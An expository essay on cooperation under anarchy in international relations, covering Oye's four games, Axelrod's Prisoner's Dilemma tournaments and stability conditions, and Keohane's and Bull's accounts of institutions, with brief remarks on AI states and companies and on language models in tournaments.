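# Cooperation under anarchy: Axelrod, Keohane and Bull, and whether their conditions hold in AI

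## What do anarchy, cooperation and institutions mean in world politics?

In the study of international relations, cooperation under anarchy is the problem of how states make and keep agreements when no government stands above them. "Anarchy" here means the absence of a common government, not chaos. Inside a country, a company that breaks a contract can end up in court, and the court can call on the police. International courts have no police, so a powerful state that breaks a treaty can ignore a ruling if it is willing to bear the consequences.

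States nevertheless keep many of their agreements. In *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye points out that arms races and arms control, trade wars and tariff truces, and financial panics and rescues have all happened without a central authority. Anarchy alone therefore cannot explain why the results vary. But it does make cooperation harder, because a government that cannot hand ultimate control of its conduct to a higher power cannot guarantee its own promises. The fear of a broken promise can prevent a deal that would have left everyone better off, and the puzzle is why this happens in some cases and not in others.

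### Cooperation and harmony

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) says that actors cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to what others want, or to what they expect others to want, through a process of policy coordination. This definition does not require the goodwill that the word suggests in ordinary speech. Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony, in which each actor pursues its own interests without considering anyone else and the others still get what they want. His example is the idealised market of the classical economists, where selfish buyers and sellers serve the common good without trying to. Harmony involves no cooperation because nobody has to adjust. Keohane uses "discord" for cases where actors' policies get in each other's way and nobody tries to adjust them.

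Trade between friendly countries illustrates the difference between harmony and cooperation. Open trade tends to benefit each country as a whole, but some industries lose when imports arrive, and those with political influence ask for protection. A government that grants it pushes the cost of adjustment onto foreign producers, whose own governments object. The countries then have to negotiate to get the gains from open trade, even though all of them would benefit.

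On this definition, cooperation presupposes actual or potential conflict and can involve threats as well as promises. It does not require formal bargaining, since one state may simply change its policy to spare another some harm. It also does not have to be admirable. Keohane (1988), in *International Institutions*, mentions rich countries that act jointly to extract resources from poor ones, and predatory governments that form aggressive alliances. He proposes to measure the effect of cooperation by comparing what happened with what would have happened had each party acted alone. This is a sensible measure, although we can only guess what would have happened without cooperation.

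### Four games

Scholars borrowed from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when self-interested states will cooperate. Specifying a game means naming the players, the choices open to them, the outcome of each combination of choices, and each player's payoff from each outcome (Axelrod 2000). In the simplest version, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). To defect is to take the uncooperative option or to break an agreement.

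Suppose two states have promised each other not to build a new missile. The literature labels the four possible outcomes from one state's point of view, with that state's move first. CC means that both states keep the promise, DC that only this state builds the missile, CD that only its rival does, and DD that both do. The table shows how both states rank the outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), in Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous of these games. State A's rank comes first in each cell.

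| | State B cooperates | State B defects |
|---|---|---|
| State A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| State A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by defecting whether B cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Players' choices depend on how they rank the four outcomes, and Oye's essay examines the main possibilities for a game played once.

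- Prisoner's Dilemma (DC > CC > DD > CD) takes its name from two suspects whom the police can convict only of a minor charge unless one informs on the other. It predicts that both players defect, to their joint loss.
- Stag Hunt (CC > DC > DD > CD) describes hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can run off after a rabbit. It predicts cooperation if each player trusts the other to cooperate, and defection if not.
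- Chicken (DC > CC > CD > DD) describes two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It predicts that each player will try to make the other yield, with a risk that neither does.
- Deadlock (DC > DD > CC > CD) describes rivals who would both rather race than disarm. It predicts mutual defection, which no agreement can improve on.

Each of the last three orderings differs from Prisoner's Dilemma by swapping two adjacent outcomes. Ranking CC above DC gives Stag Hunt, ranking CD above DD gives Chicken, and ranking DD above CC gives Deadlock. A fairly small change in what a government wants, or in what it believes its choices will lead to, can therefore make a hopeless situation manageable, or the reverse.

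Deadlock is the easiest of the four to overlook. It looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma that went badly, since in both cases two states arm against each other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma both states would prefer a treaty they could rely on, but in Deadlock there is no treaty that both would prefer, so better inspections or more trust would not help. Oye repeats a warning from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, to check for Deadlock before asking why the parties to a conflict failed to realise a common interest. Similarly, states that get along may be in harmony, with no temptation to resist.

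Governments can also change the game they are in. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, studied how steps that make one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that cooperation is more likely when a state loses little by being exploited and gains little by exploiting others, and that military technology affects both. When defence has the advantage, a state that holds back while its rival arms is in less danger. Oye adds that a state can change its own payoffs. If it buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, it has less to gain from a surprise attack, and its rival has less to fear. It can also publicise an agreement, which makes breaking it more embarrassing.

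Such steps are risky, because a state that gives up the means of exploiting others may become easier to exploit. Oye gives the example of a country that lets its inefficient industries close. This makes its commitment to open trade more believable, but leaves it badly exposed if its partners raise tariffs. States can also try persuasion. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, hoping to change how the Soviet government saw its interests.

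### Where the two schools came from

Two groups of scholars, working largely apart, tried to explain order among states that have no common government. Both were answering realism, the view that anarchy drives states to compete even where they share interests. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, builds the realist case on five assumptions: no government stands over states; every state can use force; no state can be certain that others will not use it; states want to survive as sovereign powers; and they act rationally. He infers that states will fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can relative to others. They will therefore care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival, and this concern can block a deal that would benefit both sides. Waltz (2000), in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*,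 concludes that war will recur for as long as international politics continues. Realists still make the argument, as Mearsheimer (2026) does in "The Iron Cage of International Anarchy".

American scholars who replied accepted much of this starting point. They assumed self-interested, rational states and asked why states still cooperate so often. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described the many sets of agreed rules in world politics as at least an apparent anomaly for realist theory. Robert Axelrod, also a political scientist, had meanwhile studied how strategies of reciprocity such as Tit for Tat, which answers each move in kind, can sustain cooperation between egoists. Oye edited a special issue of the journal *World Politics* in October 1985 that brought the two lines of work together and became the book *Cooperation under Anarchy* (1986). The contributors applied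 one framework to cases as different as the outbreak of war in 1914, arms races, tariff wars and the rescheduling of government debts. Oye's opening essay identifies three circumstances that help or hinder cooperation: the payoffs, the number of players, and the "shadow of the future", which is how much expected later dealings affect a choice made now. Axelrod and Keohane wrote the concluding essay together.

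The British school is older and owes little to mathematics. In the late 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation offered the historian Herbert Butterfield money to set up a British Committee on the Theory of International Politics. Martin Wight, who taught at the London School of Economics, was a leading member. According to an LSE biographical note, he published one of his finest pieces, "Why is there no International Theory?", in 1960. Hedley Bull, a younger Australian, also belonged. The committee's membership overlapped heavily with what scholars now call the English School (Kerr 2018, *Bull, Hedley (1932–1985)*). Hidemi Suganami had earlier suggested a more descriptive label, "British Institutionalists", which *World Society and English School Methods* (E-International Relations) connects with the group's interest in institutions.

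Bull came to the subject through nuclear weapons. *Remembering Hedley*, a volume of recollections, traces his career from *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961) through two years heading a new arms control research unit in the British Foreign Office. The military historian Michael Howard, who heard Bull present the draft of that first book, remembered it as making the modest argument that mistrustful sovereign powers are here to stay and that the best anyone can do is help them distrust one another a little less. Bull's best-known work, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), goes further, arguing that states can form a society whose rules they regard as binding.

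### Two meanings of "institution"

Both schools say that institutions help produce order, but they mean different things by the word. In a 1988 essay, Keohane explains that an institution can be a particular arrangement that people made at a particular time, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar treaty on tariffs. It can also be a general pattern of activity, such as marriage, although no single marriage is an institution. Bull used the word in this wider sense. He listed the institutions of international society as the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, the managing role of the great powers, and war. He included war because he meant practices that states share, whether or not they are good.

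Keohane focuses on particular arrangements, above all regimes. A regime is a negotiated set of principles, rules and procedures for one issue, such as trade or the spread of nuclear weapons. It may have an organisation attached, which can raise and spend money and take decisions. Without one, a regime consists only of what its members have agreed.

Institutions in Bull's sense are now usually called "primary institutions", a term from Buzan (2004), *The primary institutions of international society*. They are lasting practices, such as diplomacy or international law, that mostly evolved rather than being designed, and they determine who counts as a player and which moves are legitimate. Buzan calls the regimes and organisations that states deliberately create "secondary institutions". He also finds that regime scholars have mostly studied recent economic and technical matters and take states'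 wishes as given, whereas the English School has mostly studied diplomacy and war over long stretches of history and asks how shared practices made states what they are.

The two kinds of institution are connected, because states negotiating a treaty on fishing or missiles take for granted that they are sovereign, that they can bind themselves by signing, and that their envoys can meet safely. They may haggle over the terms for years without questioning any of that. People notice these underlying practices mainly when someone violates them. Keohane's example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, which drew almost universal disapproval, even from governments with little liking for the United States. Governments can challenge and replace regimes more easily, and often do.

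### States and companies in AI

The leading actors in artificial intelligence are two states, the United States and China, and the handful of frontier companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Between the two states, anarchy holds in the strict sense. Companies can find themselves in any of the four games, and Keohane's definition of cooperation covers them because it includes organisations as well as governments. But companies, unlike states, have governments above them. Two American companies can enforce a contract in an American court, and their government can impose rules on both that neither would accept alone. It can also forbid them to cooperate if it suspects they are conspiring against their customers. The position of an American company and a Chinese one is less settled, because each answers to a government but the two governments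 have no common authority above them.

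## When can reciprocity sustain cooperation without an enforcer?

Two self-interested players who meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma both defect. But rival states set arms budgets every year and trading partners revise tariffs repeatedly, so each can base its next move on what the other did last. Axelrod (1984) asked in *The Evolution of Cooperation* when such reciprocity is enough to keep egoists cooperating without anyone to enforce their promises. His mathematical answer has held up well, and better than his case for the strategy Tit for Tat.

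### Two computer tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma well, but earlier research gave him little help because most experiments used people who had never seen the game before. So he invited game theorists to submit computer programs, each a complete rule for choosing a move based on the moves so far. He received fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Every program played 200 moves against each of the others, against a copy of itself, and against RANDOM, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. The table gives the points for each move and the letters used for them in the literature.

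| Outcome for the player | Payoff | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Defects alone (DC) | T, the temptation | 5 |
| Both cooperate (CC) | R, the reward | 3 |
| Both defect (DD) | P, the punishment | 1 |
| Cooperates alone (CD) | S, the sucker's payoff | 0 |

The program with the most points over all its matches won, however many of them it lost. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

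Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted Tit for Tat, which came first with an average score of 504. It was also the simplest entry, cooperating on the first move and then copying the opponent's previous move.

Niceness separated the good programs from the bad ones. Axelrod calls a program "nice" if it is never the first to defect (he disregarded defections in the last few moves). The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others scored 401. A program named JOSS shows what went wrong for the others. It played like Tit for Tat, except that it defected 10% of the time after the opponent had cooperated. In its match with Tit for Tat, it first did this on the sixth move. Tit for Tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated in turn, and the two kept alternating defections. On move 25 JOSS made another unprovoked defection, and from then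 on both programs defected on every move. JOSS won the match by 241 points to 236, but both scores were far below the nice programs' averages.

Axelrod sent his analysis to everyone who wanted to enter a second tournament. He received 62 entries from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to university professors. This time nobody knew how long a match would last. Anyone could submit Tit for Tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again.

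The second tournament was a harder test because some entrants set out to exploit the lessons that others had drawn from the first. Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. One program that hurt it was TESTER, which itself finished only 46th. TESTER defected on the first move to test the opponent's response. If the opponent ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played Tit for Tat. Otherwise it went on to defect every other move, which Tit for Two Tats never retaliated against.

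Axelrod attributes Tit for Tat's success to four properties. It is nice, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It is retaliatory, which discourages opponents from continuing to defect. It is forgiving, because it punishes a defection once and then returns to cooperation if the opponent does. It is also clear, so an opponent can work out that cooperating is the best response.

Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book, cites Roy Behr's finding that it therefore cannot win if the aim is to beat the other player. Axelrod answers that players with that aim are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma but in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss and constant defection is best. The review reasonably replies that a state can care about relative gains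 without caring only about them.

### How much the future has to matter

Axelrod calls a strategy collectively stable if, when everyone uses it, no newcomer who plays differently can score more against the existing players than they score against one another. Whether Tit for Tat is collectively stable depends on the discount parameter, w, which is the weight of the next move relative to the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower when players are impatient or their dealings may soon end. If w is 0.9, a point on the next move is worth 0.9 points now, and a point on the move after that is worth 0.81. One point on every move forever is then worth 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w), or 10 points.

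A player who faces Tit for Tat has three plans worth comparing:

- Always cooperating earns R on every move, which is worth R/(1 − w).
- Always defecting earns T once and P from then on, which is worth T + wP/(1 − w).
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + wS)/(1 − w²).

Tit for Tat responds only to the other player's last move, so it is always in one of two states, about to cooperate or about to defect. The best reply can therefore make the same move every time Tit for Tat is in a given state. So if neither constant defection nor alternation beats cooperation, no other plan does.

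Cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when R/(1 − w) ≥ T + wP/(1 − w), which gives w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). It does at least as well as alternation when R(1 + w) ≥ T + wS, which gives w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Tit for Tat is therefore stable if and only if w is at least as large as the larger of these two fractions. The numerator of both, T − R, is the extra gain from defecting once.

With the tournament payoffs, the fractions are 2/4 and 2/3, so w must be at least 2/3. The next table shows what each plan earns against Tit for Tat for three values of w.

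| w | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 |

Axelrod's book prints 6.2 for the last entry, but his formula gives 5.5. At 0.6, a player gains nothing by always defecting, but can still gain by defecting, accepting the punishment and defecting again.

The threshold for w rises with the temptation, T. It is 1/3 if T is 4 instead of 5, and 5/6 if T is 5.5, and it approaches 1 as T approaches 6. If T is above 6, the players do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating on every move, so the game no longer fits Axelrod's definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

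Similarly, when a manufacturer is close to bankruptcy, even its best customers begin to refuse payment and complain about quality. They no longer expect to need the manufacturer, so w has fallen even though the contracts are unchanged.

Stability does not explain how cooperation begins. Constant defection is also collectively stable, whatever the value of w, because a lone cooperator among defectors does worse than they do. Axelrod's solution is a small cluster of newcomers who play Tit for Tat and have some of their dealings with one another. With w at 0.9, two Tit for Tat players earn 30 points each from their dealings, a Tit for Tat player earns 9 against a constant defector, and two defectors earn 10 each. If a fraction p of a newcomer's dealings are with other newcomers, it averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds 10 once p is above 1/21, or slightly less than 5%. But world politics has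 few players, and a state cannot choose its main rival as a firm can choose its suppliers.

### Known endings and many equilibria

These results assume that nobody knows which move will be the last. Suppose instead that both players know the game will end after move 200. Defecting on that move cannot be punished later, so both defect. Nothing they do on move 199 can then change what happens on move 200, so both defect on move 199 as well. The same reasoning applies to move 198 and every move before it, so the players never cooperate. This holds however distant the end is, as long as both players know when it will come and expect each other to reason this way. A known point after which retaliation would no longer hurt has the same effect, even if the relationship continues.

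People and programs do not always follow this logic. Entrants to the first tournament knew that matches would last exactly 200 moves, yet the leading programs cooperated almost to the end. Axelrod also simulated the evolution of the second tournament's programs, letting the successful ones multiply. John Nachbar noticed that the simulation used matches of fixed length, in which only defectors would have survived if every possible strategy had been present. The game theorist Ken Binmore, reviewing Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*, accepts this point but doubts that it overturns the results, because none of the submitted programs exploited the ending and Bruce Linster got similar results with an infinitely repeated game.

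When a game has no known end, cooperation is possible but not inevitable. Game theorists had known this since the 1950s as the folk theorem. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Under the theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any average result can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee itself P, or 1 point a move, by always defecting, so every feasible result that gives both players more than that qualifies.

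Many of these results are unfair. Axelrod describes a bully who alternates between defection and cooperation, and who will never cooperate again if the victim defects once. The victim always cooperates unless the bully defects twice in a row. The bully averages 4 points a move and the victim 1.5. Defecting would leave the victim with 1 point a move, so the victim does better to put up with the bullying if w is above 1/2. Both players are following a form of reciprocity, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. A long future therefore does not determine how rivals will divide the gains, or even whether they will cooperate.

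The strategy also affects how long a future the players need. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. Axelrod (2000) notes in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* that it can sustain cooperation in less favourable conditions than any other strategy. With the tournament payoffs it needs w of only 1/2, because an opponent who defects can never restore cooperation. But it is also dangerous. It came 52nd in the second tournament, the worst result of the 39 nice programs, because opponents could not know about its threat until they had triggered it.

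### Live and let live

Axelrod's best-known historical case is the Western Front in the First World War. Between major battles, troops on both sides often avoided killing the enemy as long as the enemy showed the same restraint. The sociologist Tony Ashworth, whose research Axelrod used, estimated that this "live and let live" system occurred in about a third of British divisions' tours in the trenches.

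Axelrod treats the battalions facing each other as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. On any given day it was safer to shoot to kill, whatever the enemy did, because a weakened enemy would be less dangerous if a major battle came. But both battalions preferred mutual restraint to mutual killing. The lines hardly moved, so the same units faced each other for long periods.

The restraint began in late 1914, when both sides fetched their rations at about the same hour and left each other alone while they did so. Bad weather also interrupted the fighting, and sometimes the calm continued after the weather cleared. When commanders court-martialled soldiers for open truces, the troops kept up the restraint without talking to the enemy. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, to show what they could do if provoked. Soldiers often retaliated with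 two or three shots for each one fired at them. Battalions rotating out of the line explained the arrangement to their replacements.

Some gunners fired at the same target at the same time every evening, which satisfied headquarters and harmed nobody. Soldiers on opposing sides also began to feel some obligation to each other. After one unexpected salvo, a German climbed onto the parapet, shouted, "We are very sorry about that; we hope no one was hurt," and blamed the Prussian artillery.

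A policy of raids ended the system. In each raid, between ten and 200 men attacked the enemy's trenches. Headquarters could not tell whether a soldier was aiming to miss, but a raid produced either prisoners or casualties, so nobody could fake one. Each raid brought retaliation and a desire for revenge. According to Axelrod, the British command wanted to show its French allies that it was doing its part, and did not realise that it was destroying the conditions for restraint.

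The shadow of the future was as long as before, but the battalions no longer controlled their own moves. Allied commanders believed that equal losses favoured their side, because Germany would run out of men first, so they saw no common interest in restraint. Anyone applying the theory has to identify who makes the choices, and a government may act less like a single player than a battalion did.

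Binmore is not convinced by the case because tit for tat starts by cooperating, whereas these soldiers started by killing each other. He thinks the model assumes the cooperation it should explain. This seems right about how the truces began, but the stability condition concerns what keeps cooperation going once it exists. *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* quotes Ashworth's own conclusions, which raise a different difficulty. He emphasised informal ties and unofficial negotiation between the enemies, while players in Axelrod's model communicate only through their moves. Axelrod agrees that the experience of cooperation made the soldiers care more about each other, so it is hard to say how long reciprocity alone would have kept the peace.

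### Mistakes and forgiveness

In the basic model, each player always sees what the other did. Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects, either by accident or because it misread the other's move. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each now averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. If both players make occasional random mistakes, then over a long enough match they spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 points a move, the same as if they had chosen their moves by tossing coins. Rarer mistakes delay this result but do not prevent it.

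Axelrod recognized the danger, citing family feuds that last for decades, and suggested that returning "nine-tenths of a tit for a tat" might work better. He also reran the first tournament with a 1% chance of misreading the opponent's last move, and Tit for Tat still won. This is some evidence that Tit for Tat can withstand occasional errors in matches of 200 moves, but a single run isn't conclusive.

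Axelrod's 2000 essay describes two later fixes for Tit for Tat. Generous Tit for Tat leaves some of the opponent's defections unpunished. Contrite Tit for Tat doesn't retaliate when the opponent punishes its accidental defection. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod added noise to the programs from the second tournament and found that both variants did well.

With these payoffs, a player can safely forgive up to a third of defections if its opponent is very patient. Suppose the player forgives a fraction g of defections. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 points when it defects and an average of 3g when it cooperates. Its average per move is (5 + 3g)/2, which exceeds the 3 points from steady cooperation once g is above 1/3. The limit is lower for a less patient opponent, and it falls to zero when w is 2/3. So players who often misread each other, and therefore most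 need forgiveness, can safely forgive only if they also expect a long future.

### Did the winner depend on the field?

Binmore's main objection is that Tit for Tat won because of the programs that happened to enter. In Linster's version of the evolutionary simulation, Tit for Tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little more than a sixth of the population. When Linster systematically varied the starting mix of the 63 programs, it was the most common only about a quarter of the time. When he started with a set of very simple strategies instead, Grim Trigger usually took more than half of the population. Daniel Probst ran much longer simulations in which new strategies could appear, and the winners began by trying to exploit their opponents and cooperated only with those who resisted.

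Axelrod had partly anticipated this. He proved that no strategy is best against every opponent when the future matters enough, and he ran six altered versions of the second tournament, five of which Tit for Tat won. He also argued that exploitative programs do well only until they run out of victims. In his simulation, a program named HARRINGTON grew for about 200 generations and then died out along with the programs it exploited. Binmore replies that this result depends on the starting population, and that a small, steady supply of new victims would let exploiters survive. Axelrod attributes Grim Trigger's success to Linster's choice of simple strategies, some of which keep trying to cooperate however often they are punished.

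In a reanalysis of the first tournament, the success of nice programs as a group was more robust to a change of format than Tit for Tat's own win. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) applied the original scores to a format with three groups of five programs and a final between the group winners. (Amnon Rapoport, the first author, is not the Rapoport who submitted Tit for Tat.) Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, Tit for Tat won only 11% of the contests, while another program won 30%. The eight nice programs together won 99.7%.

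In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code for the second tournament's programs working again and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate variant of Tit for Tat that could break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31%. Knight and colleagues also added many newer strategies and concluded that the original field had especially favoured Tit for Tat. The evidence for not defecting first is thus stronger than the evidence for Tit for Tat, although Probst's simulations count against both.

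Researchers have also put language models into such tournaments. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies, with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance that a match would end after each round. If players discount future rounds only because the match might end, w is 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25. The first two values are above the threshold for Axelrod's payoffs, and the third is below it. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) used Axelrod's payoffs and repeated each pairing 20 times. The models' wins and the difference in scores both increased with the number of rounds. This does not show that the models had learned to cooperate, since Tit for Tat never outscores its opponent and so would have no wins.

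A more fundamental challenge came from William Press and Freeman Dyson in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012). They found strategies that let one player fix the relation between the two scores, whatever the other does. One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating alone, 7/26 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection. Over a long match, its average score per move exceeds the 1 point for mutual defection by three times as much as the opponent's does. The opponent does best by cooperating every time, which earns it about 1.9 points a move and the player using the strategy about 3.7.

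The opponent can refuse, however. Against Tit for Tat, which keeps the two scores almost equal, the extortioner and its opponent both end up with 1 point a move. Two of these extortioners also get 1 point each. In *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games* (2013), Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that these low scores keep extortion from lasting in reasonably large populations, although it can last in very small ones. That exception matters for world politics, where a handful of powerful states deal with each other and a weaker one may find an unequal bargain better than none.

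## What do institutions add if they cannot enforce their rules?

Tit for Tat requires each player to see what the other did, and it works best between two players. Governments often deal with dozens of partners, cannot always tell what those partners are doing, and disagree about which of many possible bargains to strike. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane argues that governments build international regimes largely to reduce these problems, even though most regimes cannot punish anyone.

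Keohane was also answering the worry that the trade and monetary regimes would decay as American power declined. The United States had led their construction after 1945, but by the early 1980s it was less dominant. The theory of hegemonic stability predicted decay because it held that cooperation needs one dominant state to organise it. Keohane thought the regimes could outlast American dominance.

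### Why egoists would want a regime

Keohane starts by granting the realists' assumption that states are rational egoists. Earlier writers on institutions had been vague about motives, so critics could accuse them of relying on goodwill. He wanted to show that the realists' pessimism did not follow even from their own premises.

The next step comes from the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose soot from a paint factory dirties the washing that a laundry hangs outdoors. Drying it indoors would cost the laundry $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law makes polluters pay for the damage they cause, the factory will spend the $10,000. If the factory has the right to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, which leaves each of them $5,000 better off. The soot stops in both cases, and the law determines only who pays.

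World politics resembles the second case, since a state that suffers from a neighbour's conduct usually cannot force the neighbour to pay. It is tempting to conclude that states can bargain their way to every worthwhile agreement, and that any failure must reflect a real conflict of interest. Keohane concludes the opposite. Coase's result depends on clear legal rights, full information and costless bargaining, and world politics offers none of these. States will therefore miss many agreements that would have benefited all of them, which gives them a reason to build arrangements that supply some of what is missing. (Costless bargaining has its own problem. With three or more parties, a rival group may always be able to tempt someone away from the current deal, so the bargaining never ends.)

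Information matters most in Keohane's account, which borrows from another economist, George Akerlof. Suppose half of the used cars on sale are sound and worth $10,000, while the other half are "lemons" worth $2,000. Only the sellers know which kind they have. Buyers will offer no more than the average of $6,000, so the owners of sound cars keep them, and someone who would have paid $9,000 for a sound car cannot find one. A dealer with a reputation to protect can make some of these sales because buyers have reason to trust what the dealer tells them.

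Like a seller who knows more about the goods than the buyer, a government that proposes a treaty knows better than its partners whether it intends to comply, so they will discount its promise. Keohane infers that secrecy can hurt a government. One whose internal debates are visible to outsiders may find it easier to convince them that it is serious, though American officials often complained that leaks put them at a disadvantage.

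Insurers face two further problems that also arise between states. People may become careless once they are insured, much as a large bank may lend recklessly if it expects the central bank to rescue it. The people most eager to buy insurance may also be the worst risks. Similarly, the states most eager to join a scheme to share research may be technically weak ones with much to gain and little to contribute.

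### What a regime supplies

A regime makes agreements easier to reach. Its members settle the general rules once instead of renegotiating them for every dispute, and they often have a regular place to meet and a secretariat to prepare the talks. Each additional issue then takes less work than it would on its own. A regime also groups related issues, which makes trades between them easier. A ministry that handles both tariffs and customs procedures can give way on one to gain on the other, but if the concession falls on a different ministry, that ministry has strong reason to resist.

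Regimes also reduce uncertainty. Agreed rules give governments a standard for judging each other's conduct, and a secretariat can give all members the same information. Officials who work together for years learn a good deal about what their counterparts' governments are likely to do.

This helps explain why a government might obey a rule even when it would gain from breaking it. Keohane calls it "myopic self-interest" when a government considers one issue in isolation. For example, a country's manufacturers of nuts and bolts might want import quotas that would break the rules of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The quotas might be worth having in themselves, but not if other members respond by closing their markets to the country's semiconductors.

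Keohane puts little weight on formal retaliation. When he wrote, GATT members had used its provisions for retaliation only once, without much effect. Retaliating hurts the country that does it, and a breach that does a little harm to many countries may not give any one of them enough reason to respond. He also doubts that fear of setting a bad precedent keeps governments from breaking rules, because most of the damage from a bad precedent falls on others.

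Reputation is more promising because the government that breaks a rule is the one that suffers. Other governments will be slower to make agreements with it, or will demand better terms. But Keohane notes in a footnote that reputation restrains a government only if its conduct is not secret and others can still retaliate effectively. A regime that cannot detect violations therefore loses much of its value.

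Regimes are hard to create for the same reasons that make them useful, and governments are reluctant to abandon one they could not easily replace. Keohane draws on the economist Oliver Williamson's model of cooperation among a few large firms. In that model, competing firms start to cooperate only after conditions improve greatly, and once they are cooperating they continue until conditions get much worse. Similarly, a regime may survive conditions in which nobody could have created it.

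Keohane's argument explains regimes by their effects, which is risky because an institution may be useful without having arisen for that reason. Keohane answers that governments can anticipate an institution's effects. Oil-consuming countries created the International Energy Agency in 1974, after the oil crisis, because they expected it to make their supplies more secure. His explanation seems right for that agency, but it has to be shown case by case, and it does not prove that a different design would have worked less well.

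### Three changes to the game

In the concluding essay of *Cooperation under Anarchy*, Axelrod and Keohane connect regimes to the theory of repeated games. They argue that regimes reinforce reciprocity instead of replacing it, and can do so by changing the payoffs, lengthening the shadow of the future, and breaking a game with many players into smaller ones.

A small change in payoffs can make cooperation much easier to sustain. If a regime made a breach embarrassing enough to reduce the defector's payoff by one point in Axelrod's tournament game, the minimum discount parameter needed for Tit for Tat to be stable would halve.

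Regular meetings may lengthen the shadow of the future, as may rules that make a single breach evidence of how a government will behave on other issues. This effect is less certain than the effect institutions have on payoffs. For example, annual conferences will do little to lengthen the shadow of the future for two governments that expect to be at war next year.

Cooperation is harder in large groups because each member can hope that the others will do the work. Lipson (1985), in *Bankers' Dilemmas*, studied how commercial banks dealt with governments that could not repay their loans. Every rescheduling involved hundreds of banks. When Mexico ran short of money in 1982, its creditors eventually agreed to increase their outstanding loans by 7%, so a bank that was owed $10 million had to lend another $700,000. If the other banks lent enough to keep Mexico solvent, a bank that refused would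 have had its old loan protected without lending more. But if many banks had refused, the rescue would have failed and all of them would have suffered.

The largest banks dealt with one another every day and expected to continue, so they could return favours or retaliate. They formed committees to negotiate on behalf of all the creditors. Smaller banks had fewer international ties and were more likely to hold out. According to Lipson, the toughest battles over the new Mexican loans were with banks in the southwestern United States, which already had bad energy loans and had mostly lent to Mexico to support local trade. The committees relied on the large banks' domestic ties to these smaller banks. In effect, the large banks replaced one game among hundreds of players with a small game among themselves and many games, each between a large bank and a smaller one.

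Mexico had approached the US Federal Reserve, the US Treasury and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) before going to the banks, because only the American government could arrange a loan of several billion dollars quickly enough. Central banks also occasionally backed the committees' efforts to get small banks to cooperate. The case is good evidence that dividing a large game can help, but weaker evidence about cooperation under anarchy, because the American banks answered to regulators who did not want the reschedulings to fail.

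### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Tit for Tat is an example of what Keohane calls specific reciprocity, in which particular partners exchange things of equal value. In *Reciprocity in international relations* (International Organization, 1986), he contrasts it with diffuse reciprocity, in which the partners may be a whole group and nobody keeps strict accounts. A member contributes because it feels some obligation to the group and expects the group to keep working, without expecting each recipient to repay it.

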